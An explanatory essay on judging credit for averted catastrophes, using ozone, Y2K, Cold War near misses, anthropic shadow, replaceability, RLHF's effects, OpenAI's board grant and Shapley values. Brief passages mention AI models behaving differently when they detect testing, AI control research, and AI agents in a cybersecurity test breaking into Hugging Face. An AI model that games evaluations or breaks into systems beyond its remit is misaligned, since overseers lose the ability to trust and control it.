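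The simulations therefore estimate the benefit of controlling these chemicals compared with never controlling them. The treaty itself made less difference if governments would otherwise have acted ten years later, or if manufacturers would have switched to substitutes on their own. Atmospheric models can't show what politicians, companies and consumers would have done without the treaty. The estimated benefits up to about 2020 are fairly secure, because a different growth rate or a later treaty would have had less time to change the result. The forecast of complete collapse is conditional on unlimited growth. It shows how dangerous that growth would have been, but doesn't estimate how likely it was.

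### What an AI catastrophe lacks

Even with these gaps, the ozone case is about as easy to check as an averted catastrophe can be. Scientists know the mechanism and can measure the chlorine before it does damage. When atmospheric levels of CFC-11, a banned chemical, began to fall more slowly than expected after 2012, they traced part of the slowdown to new emissions from eastern China, mainly from two provinces. For Y2K, the mechanism inside each machine was just as clear, engineers could look for faults in advance, and countries prepared to very different degrees.

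A claim to have helped avert an AI catastrophe is much harder to support, because there is no agreed mechanism by which the way a company trains a model leads to humans losing control of it, and so there are no equations to run with and without the safety work. Someone could still write a simulation by assigning a probability to each step towards disaster, but every probability would be an assumption, as the CFC growth rate was, and the simulation would have no well-tested science behind it comparable to the chemistry of ozone.

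Comparing developers doesn't work for a catastrophe that kills everyone, because the customers of careful and careless developers would die together. It could work for smaller harms, such as dangerous advice or damaged files, if some developers use a safeguard and others do not. Even then, developers read each other's research and copy each other's methods, so a careless company might, like Italy, have a good record because of work done by others.

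Precursors are the most promising of the three. Developers can test a model for deceptive behaviour or dangerous skills, and can compare versions with and without a particular safeguard. This is the closest equivalent to setting a clock forward, but the engineers at Chrysler could reproduce the exact moment they feared, whereas people who test AI models have to guess what a dangerous situation will look like. A model may also behave differently in real use if it can distinguish a test from real use. Atmospheric scientists can calculate ozone loss from chlorine levels, but no one knows how to calculate the probability of a catastrophe from a test result.

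Y2K also had a date, so by the end of 2000 people could count the failures and argue about them. AI has no date after which the danger will have passed, so a decade without a catastrophe might mean only that one had not happened yet. Testing a model with and without a safeguard can show that the safeguard prevents a particular kind of failure in that model. It can't show whether such failures would ever have added up to a catastrophe, and the clock tests couldn't show this for Y2K either.

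## What do near misses and survival prove?

Unlike a test or simulation, a near miss seems to be a real case in which the feared disaster began to happen and someone stopped it. The best-known example comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, when the United States blockaded Cuba to make the Soviet Union remove its nuclear missiles from the island.

### The torpedo on B-59

Four Soviet diesel submarines had set out for Cuba on 1 October. Each carried one nuclear torpedo, about as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but the US Navy did not know about these weapons. On 27 October American ships cornered one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges the size of hand grenades as a signal to surface. Washington had sent Moscow an explanation of this signal, but according to the National Security Archive (2012), a research institute that publishes declassified documents,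 the submarine captains later said the message never reached them.

In the popular version of what followed, retold in Arms Control Wonk (2010), the three senior officers on board had promised to fire the torpedo only if they all agreed. Two voted to fire, and the third, Vasily Arkhipov, voted against. Thomas Blanton, the Archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy called Vasili Arkhipov saved the world".

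The story became famous through Vadim Orlov, who led a radio intercept team on the submarine. The National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)* describes about four hours of explosions beside the hull, in heat of 45–50°C, with men fainting from the bad air. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not reach Moscow and thought war might have begun. He ordered the officer responsible for the nuclear torpedo to ready it and shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Then he controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface. Orlov mentions no vote or veto. His account is also consistent with overdetermination, in which two or more contributions were each enough to prevent the outcome, since Savitsky might have calmed down without advice.

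Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, is known to have spoken about that night in public only once, in Moscow in 1997. In this talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he never mentions an order to prepare the torpedo or any part he played in stopping one. He places the danger after the submarine had surfaced, when an American plane dazzled the men on the bridge with searchlights and fired its cannon. He recalled that Savitsky was too shocked to give orders, and that by the time Savitsky could see again, the plane was clearly firing past them. But Arkhipov conceded that a captain might have dived on instinct, and that once the submarine was underwater, nobody aboard would have doubted they were at war. He was also angry at a newspaper for revealing the affair, which he took as an attack on the Soviet armed forces, so he had a motive for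 playing it down.

Other submariners described details that Arkhipov left out. In *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, the historian Svetlana Savranskaya (2005) drew on eyewitnesses and concluded that difficult conditions might have led captains to consider using their nuclear weapons more than once. In 2012 she interviewed Ryurik Ketov, who was commanding a different submarine that night (National Security Archive, 2022). Ketov said that Savitsky panicked when the plane opened fire, and called for a dive and for the nuclear torpedo. By his account, a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov, still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo officer.

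Peace News summarises a third version, which the historian Serhii Plokhy pieced together from the memories of B-59's navigator and one of its torpedo officers. In this version, Savitsky gives the order twice, once underwater and once after surfacing. The second time he does get below, and preparations begin. While the signals officer is stuck behind him, Arkhipov sees an American destroyer flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour. Neither of Plokhy's witnesses saw what happened on the tower. They also disagree with Ketov about whether the order got through, which matters a great deal in judging how close B-59 came to launching.

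*U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) reported that Savitsky's fellow captains did not believe he would have given such an order. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at Sea* (Voorhees, 2023) compared nine published accounts, found many contradictions, and concluded that nobody involved should be called the man who saved the world. The historian Sergey Radchenko called the evidence for Arkhipov's role "not particularly convincing" in an interview for Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024). In Engelsberg Ideas' *The use and abuse of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, he endorsed another historian's view that the chance of Savitsky's actions leading to nuclear war was "exceedingly small".

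Radchenko had hoped that files Russia declassified in 2022 would settle what happened on B-59, but he found nothing about it in them. The captains' own draft report from December 1962 doesn't mention an incident on the submarine either. The omission is poor evidence for either side, because the officers would have had nothing to report if no incident occurred and would have wanted to hide it if they had nearly started a nuclear war.

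Three men who were on board report that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared, so he probably gave some form of that order. It is less certain that Arkhipov changed Savitsky's mind, and much less certain that a nuclear war would have followed if he had not.

### The last person to act

Stanislav Petrov has a similar reputation. In September 1983 he was on duty at a Soviet command centre when early-warning satellites reported five American missiles on their way. He judged this to be a false alarm and told his superiors so. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected off clouds. Radchenko considers the evidence for this episode a little unreliable too.

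Petrov could not launch anything himself. If he had reported the attack as real, a strike would still have required his superiors to believe him and the country's leaders to order it, and ground radars would have had several minutes to look for the missiles and find none. With those checks, the alarm would probably have ended harmlessly without him, but nobody knows how well they would have worked when frightened leaders had a few minutes to decide.

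Petrov and Arkhipov, then, were each the last person who had to act, because the danger ended with him, but neither was the last safeguard. Earlier safeguards had visibly failed by then, so each man's decision seemed to prevent a war by itself. An earlier safeguard that works makes much less of a story. On B-130, another of the four submarines, Captain Nikolai Shumkov ordered his crew to prepare their torpedoes, including the nuclear one, apparently to impress the political officer. According to an account that Burr and Blanton cite, the weapon's security officer warned him that they could not arm it without permission from headquarters, a rule whose author is unknown.

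The last person's success also prevents anyone from learning how much it was needed. Because B-59 did not fire, nobody found out whether the crew would have obeyed an order to fire, or how President Kennedy would have responded to the sinking of an aircraft carrier.

Suppose that an officer talks a captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. Without the officer, three more things would have had to go wrong before a global nuclear war. The crew would have had to launch the weapon, the other side would have had to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and both governments would have had to let the fighting escalate. If each step had a 50% chance once the previous one had happened, the officer removed a risk of

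0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or 12.5%.

If each step had a 90% chance, the officer removed a 73% risk, and if each had a 10% chance, the officer removed a 0.1% risk. The officer acts with the same courage in every case, but the counterfactual impact differs by a factor of more than 700. Assessors disagree about these steps. Savranskaya has said that two other officers would have had to confirm any order to fire on B-59, while Burr and Blanton expected that the Americans would have answered a nuclear torpedo with nuclear weapons.

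Because the chances of each step are multiplied together, halving the chance that a crew will launch without permission lowers the risk of war as much as halving the chance that governments will then escalate. A rule written years in advance can therefore be worth as much as a brave decision during a crisis, and the rule covers every submarine in the fleet.

Multiplying averages can underestimate the risk, however, when safeguards share a weakness. An assessor might think it equally likely that everyone involved was calm, with a 10% chance of failure at each of three steps, or that everyone expected war, with a 90% chance at each. Multiplying the 50% average across the three steps gives 12.5% again, but the correct answer is the average of 0.1% and 73%, or about 36.5%. The senior officers on B-59 shared a weakness because they had all lost contact with Moscow, and any of them might have believed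 that war had started.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, has tried to reward such people with its Future of Life Award, which recognises exceptional acts that protected humanity's future, often at personal risk and without obvious reward. The first award went to Arkhipov's family in 2017, and the next honoured Petrov, who had also died. Later winners mostly worked much further from any final decision. They include Matthew Meselson, a biologist who campaigned for the ban on biological weapons; William Foege and Viktor Zhdanov, who helped eradicate smallpox; and three people who helped protect the ozone layer.

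The case for Arkhipov's award holds even if the popular version is not entirely true. If he did stop a launch, and the launch had only a 0.1% chance of starting a war that would have killed 500 million people, he saved 500,000 lives in expectation. If there is only a 20% chance that he made the difference, the figure is still 100,000. But a prize for "saving the world" implies more than that, and on the sceptics' estimates the world would almost certainly have been fine without him.

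### What survivors cannot see

People can study near misses, but nobody can look back on a catastrophe that killed everyone, so survivors may not be able to trust their own history. This problem is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only survivors are there to examine the evidence. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that this bias makes the past look safer than it was. They used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe.

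An invented example with 100 dangerous worlds and 100 safe ones shows how the bias works. Each dangerous world has an 80% chance of a grave crisis this century, and each safe world has a 20% chance. In both kinds of world, half of all crises kill everyone.

| What happens | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds |
|---|---|---|
| No crisis | 20 | 80 |
| Crisis, people survive | 40 | 10 |
| Crisis, everyone dies | 40 | 10 |

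Crises happen in 80% of the dangerous worlds, but only 40 of the 60 that survive, or 67%, have one on record. Survivors who estimate the danger from their own records will therefore tend to underestimate it. The bias grows as crises become deadlier. If every crisis killed everyone, no survivor would have a record of one, however common they were. Ćirković and his colleagues concluded that in this extreme case nobody should trust estimates based on the historical record.

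The philosopher Teruji Thomas argued in 2024 that the anthropic shadow is essentially irrelevant to estimating risks. He accepts that survivors' records omit the worst events, but points out that survival is also evidence of safety, because people are more likely to survive in a safe world. In the example, the two effects cancel exactly.

Consider people who have survived and remember no crisis. The table has 80 safe worlds like theirs and 20 dangerous ones, so the odds are four to one that their world is safe. Someone who had never heard of the anthropic shadow would have given the same answer, because a safe world is four times as likely as a dangerous one to have no crisis. To see the cancellation, split the evidence in two. Survival favours a safe world by 90 to 60, or 3 to 2. Among survivors, a calm history occurs in 80 of the 90 safe worlds but in 20 of the 60 dangerous ones, which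 favours a safe world by only 8 to 3. Multiplying the two gives

3/2 × 8/3 = 4.

The anthropic shadow is the drop from 4 to 8/3, and the evidence from survival makes up for it. This is true even if every crisis is fatal, because 80 safe worlds and 20 dangerous ones then survive, all with calm histories, and the odds are still four to one.

The dispute is about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Those who say no take survival as given and consider only what a typical survivor would see. They stop at odds of 8 to 3, a 73% chance of a safe world instead of 80%, and if every crisis were fatal they would learn nothing from a calm history. Teruji Thomas relies on the ordinary principle that beliefs should fit all the evidence a person has, which for survivors includes the fact that they survived. His view seems right for nuclear war, because someone in 1945 could have written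 down the two hypotheses, estimated how likely survival was under each, and waited to see whether people survived.

A commenter on *How good is humanity at coordination?*, an online discussion of nuclear history, calculated how much it can matter whether people count their own survival as evidence. Suppose that humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent with nuclear weapons. If it is competent, there is a 70% chance that everyone survives, a 20% chance that only one person in twenty does, and a 10% chance that nobody does. If it is incompetent, the chances of these outcomes are 10%, 20% and 70%. People who find that everyone has survived should be 87.5% confident that humanity is competent if they count their own survival as evidence, but only 52% confident if they take it for granted.

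The gap is so wide because this example gives extinction a large share of the probability. A nuclear war might well have left most people alive to remember it. Another participant pointed out that no human-made danger has yet killed even 10% of humanity. Selection can explain very little of that record, because a disaster of that size would have left nine people in ten to notice it. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is therefore close to ordinary evidence, whichever side is right about extinction.

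### Luck or good safeguards?

That evidence is hard to interpret because the same decades contain many near misses. *How good is humanity at coordination?* concludes from these near misses that people cannot be trusted with very dangerous technology. It concedes that someone who held this view in 1945 would have lost a bet on whether anyone would use nuclear weapons over the next fifty years, but argues that they would have won most bets on whether governments would behave recklessly. Those who disagree distrust dramatic stories and put more weight on the outcome. One of them argued that if things keep turning out all right, something probably stops the worst failures, even if nobody can identify it.

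Arithmetic partly supports the optimists. Suppose there have been 20 independent near misses. If each had a 50% chance of leading to nuclear war, the chance of getting through them all was about one in a million. At 10% each it was 12%, and at 1% each it was 82%. So a long list of near misses without a war is strong evidence that most did not come very close to war, but much weaker evidence that they were harmless. Survival is only about seven times as likely at 1% as at 10%, and at 10% each, another 20 near misses would bring an 88% chance of war.

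The list of near misses is also unreliable. Some incidents are missing because they are secret, as the B-59 incident was until 1995. Others may look more dangerous than they were, because historians have reasons to dramatise, as Radchenko, himself a historian, admits. Alarming findings attract readers, and warning about nuclear war looks responsible.

Even an accurate list would not separate luck from skill. One participant in the discussion compared the problem to poker, where a good player, unlike a lucky one, has some lasting quality that makes winning likely next time. Plokhy, in *A nuclear crisis is closer than you think*, attributes the escape in 1962 mainly to "sheer luck", whereas Voorhees denies that luck explains the peaceful end of the confrontation over B-59. Events on the submarines offer support for both views. It was luck that a signals officer got stuck in a hatch with his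 lamp, and no navy could plan on that. The rule that stopped Shumkov from arming his torpedo was a safeguard, and would have worked the same way the next day. Arkhipov's presence falls somewhere between luck and a safeguard. Navies try to promote steady officers, and the brigade's headquarters staff sailed on the submarines, but no rule ensured that a calm man would be on the tower when Savitsky lost his nerve.

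The designers of a safeguard can claim credit each time it works, but nobody can claim credit when luck prevents the disaster, as when a stairway happens to be blocked. People who judge only by the peaceful result will miss this difference. In experiments, participants rated a manager who avoided failure by luck about as highly as one who succeeded.

Near misses can also change the risk that follows them. Radchenko notes that Washington and Moscow set up their first hotline because of the Cuban missile crisis, and that Khrushchev, chastened by it, soon agreed to a partial ban on nuclear tests. So when a false alarm occurred in 1983, both governments had better means of checking it than they had in 1962. Pooling the two incidents to estimate a single risk per near miss will understate the danger in 1962, overstate it afterwards, and give no credit to the people who set up the hotline.

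## Would the safety work have been done anyway, and could it have done harm?

If the officials who set up the hotline between Washington and Moscow had not done so, others might have set it up a few years later. The officials' credit therefore depends partly on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work if the contributor had not.

Researchers are often highly replaceable, because people in the same field read the same papers, use the same tools and compete to solve the same problems. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, for example, arrived at natural selection independently. When a second team is close behind, the first team only changes how soon the world gets the result. Most causal credit for research is therefore for producing results earlier.

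### Six months early

Suppose that a technology carries a 2% risk of catastrophe each year, and that a researcher finds a fix that halves it. A rival would have found the same fix six months later. The researcher has lowered the yearly risk by one percentage point for half a year, which averts

(2% − 1%) × 0.5 = 0.5 percentage points.

If nobody else would ever have found the fix, it would keep reducing the risk for as long as people used the technology. The chance of a catastrophe over 20 years would be 18% instead of 33%. That 15-point reduction would mean thirty times as much credit for the same discovery.

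An assessor rarely knows which case applies. If there is a 90% chance that the rival was six months behind and a 10% chance that nobody else would have found the fix in those 20 years, the expected reduction is about two percentage points. More than three quarters of that comes from the unlikely case. Finding out whether anyone else was looking for the fix at all is therefore more useful than working out whether they were five months behind or seven.

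The value of a lead also depends on when it comes. If the technology will not become dangerous until 2040, and the rival would have had the fix by 2035, having it six months earlier prevents no harm unless other people use the time to build on the result. But if the danger lasts only six months and the lead covers all of it, the lead is worth as much as the fix itself.

A researcher who finds a fix first also frees the beaten rival to work on something else. If the rival uses the time to find a second fix, the first researcher can claim part of its effect. The same applies to jobs. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the most advanced models. Someone who wins such a job adds only the difference between their work and what the runner-up would have done in it, plus whatever the runner-up does instead.

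### Would the companies have paid for it?

In September 2026 a contributor to the effective altruism movement's online forum argued that these individual comparisons are usually too narrow. The contributor thought the amount of safety work tends to return to an equilibrium level after someone adds to it or takes some away.

Part of the argument is that companies have commercial reasons to pay for safety research, because harmful AI models damage their brands and invite lawsuits and regulation. A company will keep paying until another dollar spent on safety earns no more than another dollar spent on making its models more capable. If it reaches this point at 100 projects a year, and a charity carries out 20 of those projects and publishes the results, the company needs to do only 80. The total is still 100, so the charity's counterfactual impact is zero. A researcher who joins the company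 to work on one of these projects also changes little, because the company would otherwise have hired someone else. The argument does not apply to research that no company would pay for, such as ambitious theoretical work with no use in current products.

This argument works only if companies would have paid for the work themselves. One objection is that competition mostly rewards a company for releasing its next big model quickly. A company in a hurry may skip safety projects that would have been worth paying for in the long run, and an outsider who does them isn't duplicating the company's work. AI control, the study of how to stop an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to, may be an example. A reader of an earlier survey of AI companies' safety papers pointed out that the survey had found none on control, and that the companies seemed to have little incentive to pursue it.

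The calculations also treat one project as a perfect substitute for another. The forum contributor conceded that people who care about existential risk probably do the job better than commercial incentives alone would require, since an indifferent employee may just improve whatever measure of safety the company reports. Someone can also deserve credit for doing a project sooner, even if the company would eventually have done it anyway. In the example above, doing the work six months earlier was worth half a percentage point, which is small but well above zero.

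Researchers could roughly measure how much companies cut back when outsiders do more by comparing company spending before and after a charity enters an area. The argument includes no such figures. It justifies a funder avoiding research that a company is likely to publish in a few months anyway, but not rejecting everything that companies might find useful.

### When fewer failures mean less caution

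The argument also holds that when AI systems visibly misbehave, companies, governments and the public take it as a warning and put more effort into safety. As this effort makes failures rarer, the preparedness paradox makes past precautions look unnecessary, and people put less effort into new ones. Effort settles at a level that seems adequate for the failures people can see, even if the systems have worse faults that nobody has noticed. A project that prevents visible failures may therefore only replace the effort that those failures would have prompted.

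Recent events support the claim that failures provoke effort. In July 2026, AI agents undergoing an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One investigator of the attack called it a major warning shot, and possibly the last, on the blog Planned Obsolescence. By September, two members of Congress had introduced an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and *AI 185 preference cascade*, an issue of a weekly newsletter, said it was no longer crazy to imagine such a ban passing. Some people in the industry have also made their support for regulation depend on warnings. *Preparing for a warning shot* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that much more significant action would require stronger evidence of imminent danger.

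A bill may not become law, however, and responses to a failure don't always help. *Will there be warning shots?*, from the website accompanying the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that even a frightening and fairly unambiguous warning might bring a minimal response or one that backfires, and offers the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent. Governments may also learn the wrong lesson. After a break-in by AI agents, they could tighten computer security rules and do nothing about the risk of humans losing control of AI. The equilibrium cancels out a safety project only if the effort that a failure provokes is about as good as the project that would have prevented it. If the response is worse, prevention keeps some of its value.

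Others object to the reasoning on moral grounds. Someone who withholds a safeguard so that a small disaster will teach the world a lesson accepts certain harm for a speculative benefit. The disaster may also be unnecessary, because researchers can train a model without one of its usual safety methods, under controlled conditions, and publish what it does. If the model has alarming aims, people are warned without anyone being hurt. It is unclear whether a laboratory demonstration would move politicians as much as a real attack.

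Safety work can also lead people to take more risks. *Notes on risk compensation* describes 1975 research by the economist Sam Peltzman, who found that drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. The evidence from NASCAR, the American stock car racing series, is apparently stronger. An AI company could in principle do the same. If a safeguard halved the danger of each new model and the company responded by releasing twice as many, the total risk would stay about the same.

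A reader of *Notes on risk compensation* replied that developers would compensate only if they were already holding back for safety's sake, and doubted that they were. A driver already going at full speed cannot respond to better brakes by going faster. The author largely agreed about the present but expected developers to show more restraint once AI systems offered enormous benefits alongside enormous risks, which would make compensation strongest when the stakes were highest.

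### Did the AI safety movement change anything?

People disagree even more about the effect of the AI safety movement as a whole. A reader told Dylan Matthews that companies would have studied their models anyway because customers dislike black boxes. The same reader also argued more broadly that AI would have developed in much the same way without the movement. *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made dangerous machines familiar, so the Pope and the United Nations might have issued the same warnings once chatbots became impressive. Australia's plans for an AI safety institute seemed to be motivated more by concern about fake pornography and lost jobs than about extinction.

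Another writer makes this case more historically, by imagining a world without Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two of the first people to write at length about the dangers of superintelligence. Intro philosophy classes already covered thinking machines, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil was already predicting when computers would overtake people. Yudkowsky helped introduce founders to funders, but many other people were looking for similar opportunities. The writer guessed that without the two men, AI progress would have been perhaps six months to a year behind by 2025, with less attention to the risk of doom and less research on how to prevent it.

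Differences between companies are the best evidence on the other side. If customers' dislike of black boxes were enough to produce research into the inner workings of AI models, every large developer should do a lot of it. One defender of the movement made a rough count of citations to such research and found Anthropic and Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI, and all three far ahead of the rest. The order broadly matched an independent rating of the companies' safety practices. The search was quick and undercounted some of Anthropic's papers, and the safety rating may itself reward companies for publishing safety research. Still, commercial incentives that all the companies share don't easily explain the gap.

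Defenders also point to people who accepted lower pay to staff government safety institutes, independent testing organisations and training programmes. They think Redwood Research, a nonprofit, made a difference by pioneering AI control, which is consistent with the companies having published no control papers early on. Some add that the founders gave the field unusually careful habits of thought. This claim deserves less weight, as one reader noted, because many subcultures believe the same about themselves.

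One supporter wrote a fictional history in which nobody took superintelligence seriously. Companies discover the value of larger models later, when chips are better, and treat them as office software. Progress is slower at first and then much faster, and almost nobody is working on safety when it matters. The supporter admits that a story is not evidence, but it shows that the complaint that the movement started the AI race assumes there would otherwise have been a longer, calmer period to prepare. But latecomers can catch up quickly. In a similar discussion, someone guessed that even a ten-year head start would bring human-level AI forward by less than four years, because researchers who started later would have better hardware.

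The risk depends on how far safety research has advanced when dangerous AI arrives. If the movement brought AI forward by one year and safety research by three, the world gained two years of preparation. If the guess that it brought AI forward by six months to a year is right, the world gained time overall as long as the movement brought safety research forward by more than that. This seems likely, given how few other people were doing such research before about 2020, but the early work helps little if it doesn't apply to the systems that eventually prove dangerous.

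Safety work can also do more harm than good. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) lists bad regulation, political polarisation and a false sense of security among the possible harms. It also notes that safety activity contributed in varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Schmied is perhaps 60% confident that the field has done more good than harm so far, but says this estimate could easily change.

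### Training by human feedback

The dispute is sharpest over reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that began as safety research and became part of a very successful product. People compare pairs of answers from an AI model. A second model learns to predict which answer people will prefer, and the first is trained to produce answers that the second scores highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI as a basic step towards making AI systems do what people intend. His team refined it until it seemed ready for products, and a group under Ryan Lowe developed it further. OpenAI later used it to train ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 set off a rush of investment in AI.

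Some critics within the safety field argue that the method made AI more useful and profitable, and so sped up the arrival of dangerous systems. They also worry that it makes models pleasant without making them trustworthy, which would hide warning signs that might otherwise have slowed companies down.

Christiano answered critics of research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that it is hard to make progress on difficult alignment problems before someone has put the basic solutions into practice, and that solving real problems one at a time is a good way to advance. He also thought RLHF's commercial effect was small, because training models to imitate good human examples worked nearly as well, and because the more valuable RLHF became, the more certain it was that somebody would develop it. In his view, avoiding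 it would at best have led people to underestimate AI for longer, with a more abrupt change once they realized their mistake.

Replaceability is a problem for both sides. If other companies would soon have developed the method for profit, Christiano's team did little harm by speeding it up, but by the same reasoning it did little good. To show that the work was clearly good, its defenders need the benefits to have been harder to replace than the harms. They may have been, since a company that wanted a better chatbot would have had less reason to use the method to work towards solving harder safety problems. Critics can blame the team for the investment boom only to the extent that its work made the boom come sooner, and by 2022 several companies had both capable language models and a strong motive to make them easier to use. The claim that the boom would otherwise have come months later seems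 easier to defend than the claim that it would have come many years later. But Christiano was judging his own work, and nobody has a good estimate of how much even a few months mattered.

Later in the debate, one participant argued that safety-minded people may well have sped up AI substantially, but mostly by working directly on making it more capable rather than through their safety research. Schmied treats the worry about human feedback as historical, with people now raising it about research into models' inner workings and about tests of dangerous abilities.

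### Thirty million dollars for a board seat

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in effective altruism, awarded OpenAI $30 million, more to gain influence over the company than to enlarge its budget. The grant came with a seat on OpenAI's board for a few years. One supporter has called it quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy ever made, because a modest sum gave the funder a voice in a company that became one of the most important in the world.

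An opponent replied that the grant might also have sped up the race to build advanced AI. The supporter argued that the grant would still have been extremely worthwhile if it had made the race 0.001% faster and OpenAI 5% more focused on safety. The opponent thought a speed-up of 0.1% would probably outweigh the same 5%, but was unsure enough that a decent argument could have changed their mind. The supporter admitted that the true speed-up was probably far more than 0.001%, and estimated that people with effective altruist motives had together brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. Most of them would have worked there without the grant, so the grant is only partly responsible for that speed-up.

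An invented example shows why it is hard to tell whether the grant did good or harm. Suppose the board seat lowered the risk of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, and each month of preparation lost raises it by 0.1 points. The grant then lowered the risk overall only if it brought dangerous AI forward by less than two months. An assessor would have to know, to within a few weeks, how much one grant sped up a worldwide industry.

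People's verdicts on the grant kept changing with news about OpenAI. In July 2023 the company promised to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years, and one forum member concluded that the grant had paid off. Another pointed out that the promise covered 20% of the computing power OpenAI had at the time. If that power grew 4.2-fold each year, the rate at which the computing used to train leading models had been growing, the promised amount would be less than 0.1% of the company's total by 2027. Critics have since accused OpenAI of failing to provide even this smaller share.

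In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Before the outcome was clear, one observer saw a substantial chance that this was a major blunder and some chance that it was one of the best decisions ever made. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Another observer was unsure how to judge a grant that had rightly bought influence if somebody later used that influence badly. Credit assigned ex ante can treat the two decisions separately, because nobody in 2017 could have foreseen the dismissal, but credit assigned ex post must take the dismissal into account if the board seat helped to bring it about.

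Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy when it made the grant, said in 2023 that he considered it neither one of the organization's better grants nor one of its worse ones. He called OpenAI's overall effect highly debatable, but guessed that it was more interested in the risks of AI than whichever company would have taken its place. That guess could be right even if OpenAI has made the world more dangerous. In remarks that Schmied quotes, Karnofsky put the odds that AI safety work in general does good at worse than 51 to 49, though he still thinks it is a great cause to work in.

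### Saved by harmful work

Doubt about whether the work lowered or raised the risk undermines the earlier figure of 6.25%, which assumed that the work never caused a catastrophe. Suppose an assessor sees a 60% chance that the work cut the risk from 10% to 4%, saving six worlds in 100, and a 40% chance that it raised the risk to 16%, destroying six that would have been safe.

On average the work rescues 3.6 worlds and destroys 2.4, so 91.2 survive. The average risk with the work is 8.8%, and putting this into the original formula gives

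(0.10 − 0.088) / (1 − 0.088) = 0.013, or 1.3%.

But the formula subtracts the destroyed worlds from the rescued ones, so its result is no longer the chance that the work averted a catastrophe. For someone in a surviving world, that chance is 3.6 out of 91.2, or 3.9%. Survival is only weak evidence that the work was helpful, raising the assessor's confidence from 60% to 63%.

If the work certainly raised the risk from 10% to 16%, the formula gives about −7%, which is impossible for a probability. The true chance that the work saved a surviving world depends on how many catastrophes it also prevented. If it only caused catastrophes, the chance is zero. But if, out of 100 worlds, it saved all 10 that were otherwise doomed and destroyed 16 others, then 10 of the 84 surviving worlds owe their survival to it, a chance of about 12%. In the second case, a prize committee that ranked projects only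 by this chance would place the work above the safeguard that cut the risk to 4%.

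## How can credit be divided when many people contributed?

Assessors who agree on how much good the safety work did must still decide who gets the credit. In the invented case, a researcher, an organisation and a funder together cut the risk of a catastrophe from 10% to 4%. Suppose that the researcher and the organisation were both essential, because the organisation had nothing to build without the researcher's discovery and nobody else would have built it. The funder helped but was not essential, because without its money the other two would still have reached some of the manufacturers and cut the risk by three percentage points instead of six.

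Without the researcher, none of the six points would have been removed, so the researcher's counterfactual impact is six. The organisation's is also six, and the funder's is three. These add up to 15 points, though the three of them together removed only six and there were only 10 to remove.

### Counting the same points twice

None of the three contributors is exaggerating, but adding up their claims overstates their combined impact. A foundation that supported all three could easily make this mistake by adding up the figures in their annual reports and believing that it had removed 15 points of risk. A funder that offered a prize of $1 million per point of counterfactual impact would owe $15 million for a benefit that it valued at $6 million.

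One fix is to shrink every claim by the same proportion until they add up to six. The researcher and the organisation would then get 2.4 points each and the funder 1.2. This method fails when contributors duplicate each other's work. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, uses the example of calculus, which Newton and Leibniz both invented. If either had never lived, the other would still have invented it, so both counterfactual impacts are zero, and scaling them cannot make them add up to one invention.

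Another fix is to credit each contributor with what they added when they joined, in order of arrival. The researcher came first and, working alone, did not reduce the risk. The risk fell by three points when the organisation joined and by three more when the funder did. These credits add up to six, but the researcher gets none, even though everything depended on the researcher's discovery. The rule also rewards waiting. Sempere imagines a donor who lets someone else pay for half of a project, then pays for the other half and claims the entire benefit.

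### Averaging over every order

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, averages what each contributor adds over every order in which they could have joined, so it does not depend on who actually came first. Three contributors can join in six orders.

| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Organisation adds | Funder adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, organisation, funder | 0 | 3 | 3 |
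| Organisation, researcher, funder | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Researcher, funder, organisation | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Funder, researcher, organisation | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Organisation, funder, researcher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Funder, organisation, researcher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | **2.5** | **2.5** | **1** |

The averages add up to six, as they must, because each row does.

Ten contributors could join in more than 3.6 million orders, so the usual formula groups together all the orders in which the same people come before contributor *i*:

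φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

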